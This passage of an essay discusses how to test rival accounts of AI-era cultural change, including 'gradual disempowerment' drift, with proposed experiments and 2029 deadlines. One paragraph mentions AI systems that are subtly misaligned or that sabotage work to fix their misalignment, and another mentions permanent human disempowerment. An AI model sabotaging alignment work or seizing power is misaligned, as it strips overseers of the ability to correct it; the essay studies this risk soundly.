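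A claim that nobody can test yet may still be true. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* gives the example of atoms, which were too small to detect for most of the theory's history. It argues that dubious theories more often fail because a lot of evidence builds up against them while their defenders make excuses. For drift, the warning sign would be a defender who answered each disappointing result by moving the predicted harm further into the future.

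Defenders of the other accounts can also explain away contrary evidence. Frankfurt School theorists can change who they say benefits, as Elster complained that Marxists in general do. Someone who believes that the system binds owners can say that competition required whatever an owner does. And if whatever people watch counts as what they want, no viewing figures could refute the audience account.

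The philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues' account of drift includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. It leaves out strikes, protests, political conflict and other ways people might resist. He compares technology to an open door, an image from a history of warfare, because people still have to decide whether to walk through it. This is a fair criticism of the scenario, though Kulveit and colleagues do propose ways for people to respond.

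Resistance also makes drift harder to test. Jedlička describes how a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because depositors withdraw their money. A warning can instead prevent what it predicts. If governments read about drift and pass laws against it, and drift never happens, the warning may have been wrong or it may have worked. The best evidence would come from comparing countries that passed such laws with similar countries that didn't.

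### What would count against each account, and by when

Any deadline is partly arbitrary, but the end of 2029 is reasonable for most of these tests because it gives researchers three years and AI is changing quickly.

To test the owners' account, researchers could collect twenty sales of newspapers, platforms and streaming services in which the new owner's wishes were known beforehand. They would record whether content moved toward those wishes, compared with similar outlets that weren't sold. If owners had no effect, about ten of the twenty would match by luck, and the chance of fifteen or more matches would be only about 2%. A result near ten by the end of 2029 would count against at least the version of the account in which individual owners get the culture they want. Testing the wider claim about capital as a whole would require a comparison with public or charitable ownership.

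The system account would be hard to defend if, by the same date, owners in competitive markets had repeatedly chosen to give up profitable but harmful features without losing much money or many users. These owners would have to be in ordinary financial health, because a founder with a near-monopoly can afford to give up profit, and her example would show little.

Researchers can test the audience account sooner, by the end of 2028, because the experiments are short. The finding that students would pay for a campus without TikTok is already evidence against it for one product and one group. If researchers repeat that experiment with older people and in other countries, and most users still want the products they use to disappear, the account fails for social platforms. It might still hold for films and recorded music, which people can easily enjoy or ignore on their own. Researchers could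 also pay people to try a different feed for a month and then let them choose. If most kept the new feed, the old one probably wasn't what they wanted.

Two results by the end of 2029 would count heavily against drift. One is that the coefficient on machine copying stays near zero even in markets where AI systems do most of the copying. The other is that a thorough search finds no harmful trend that owners have tried and failed to stop for two years. If the coefficient were large but owners could still reverse the trends they disliked, that would support power concentration instead.

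A defender could reply that AI in 2029 was still too weak. That might be true, but Davidson gives a reason not to extend the deadline indefinitely. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that drift is most distinctive when AI systems are slightly out of line with what people want but aren't trying to seize power. He doubts this would last, because companies could set millions of very capable systems to work on fixing the misalignment. Either the systems would help fix it, or they would turn out to be sabotaging the work, which is a different and more familiar danger. Small misalignments that persisted for years despite serious efforts to remove them would be evidence for drift.

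No result by 2029 could show that a loss was permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence along with every realistic means of regaining it. Researchers can test whether people still have those means. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. For example, a newspaper could have its editors choose every story without AI for one week a year. If they managed easily, the newspaper could still change course. If nobody remembered how, or so many readers left that the owner ended the exercise early, this would suggest, well before 2029, that the newspaper might no longer be able to.
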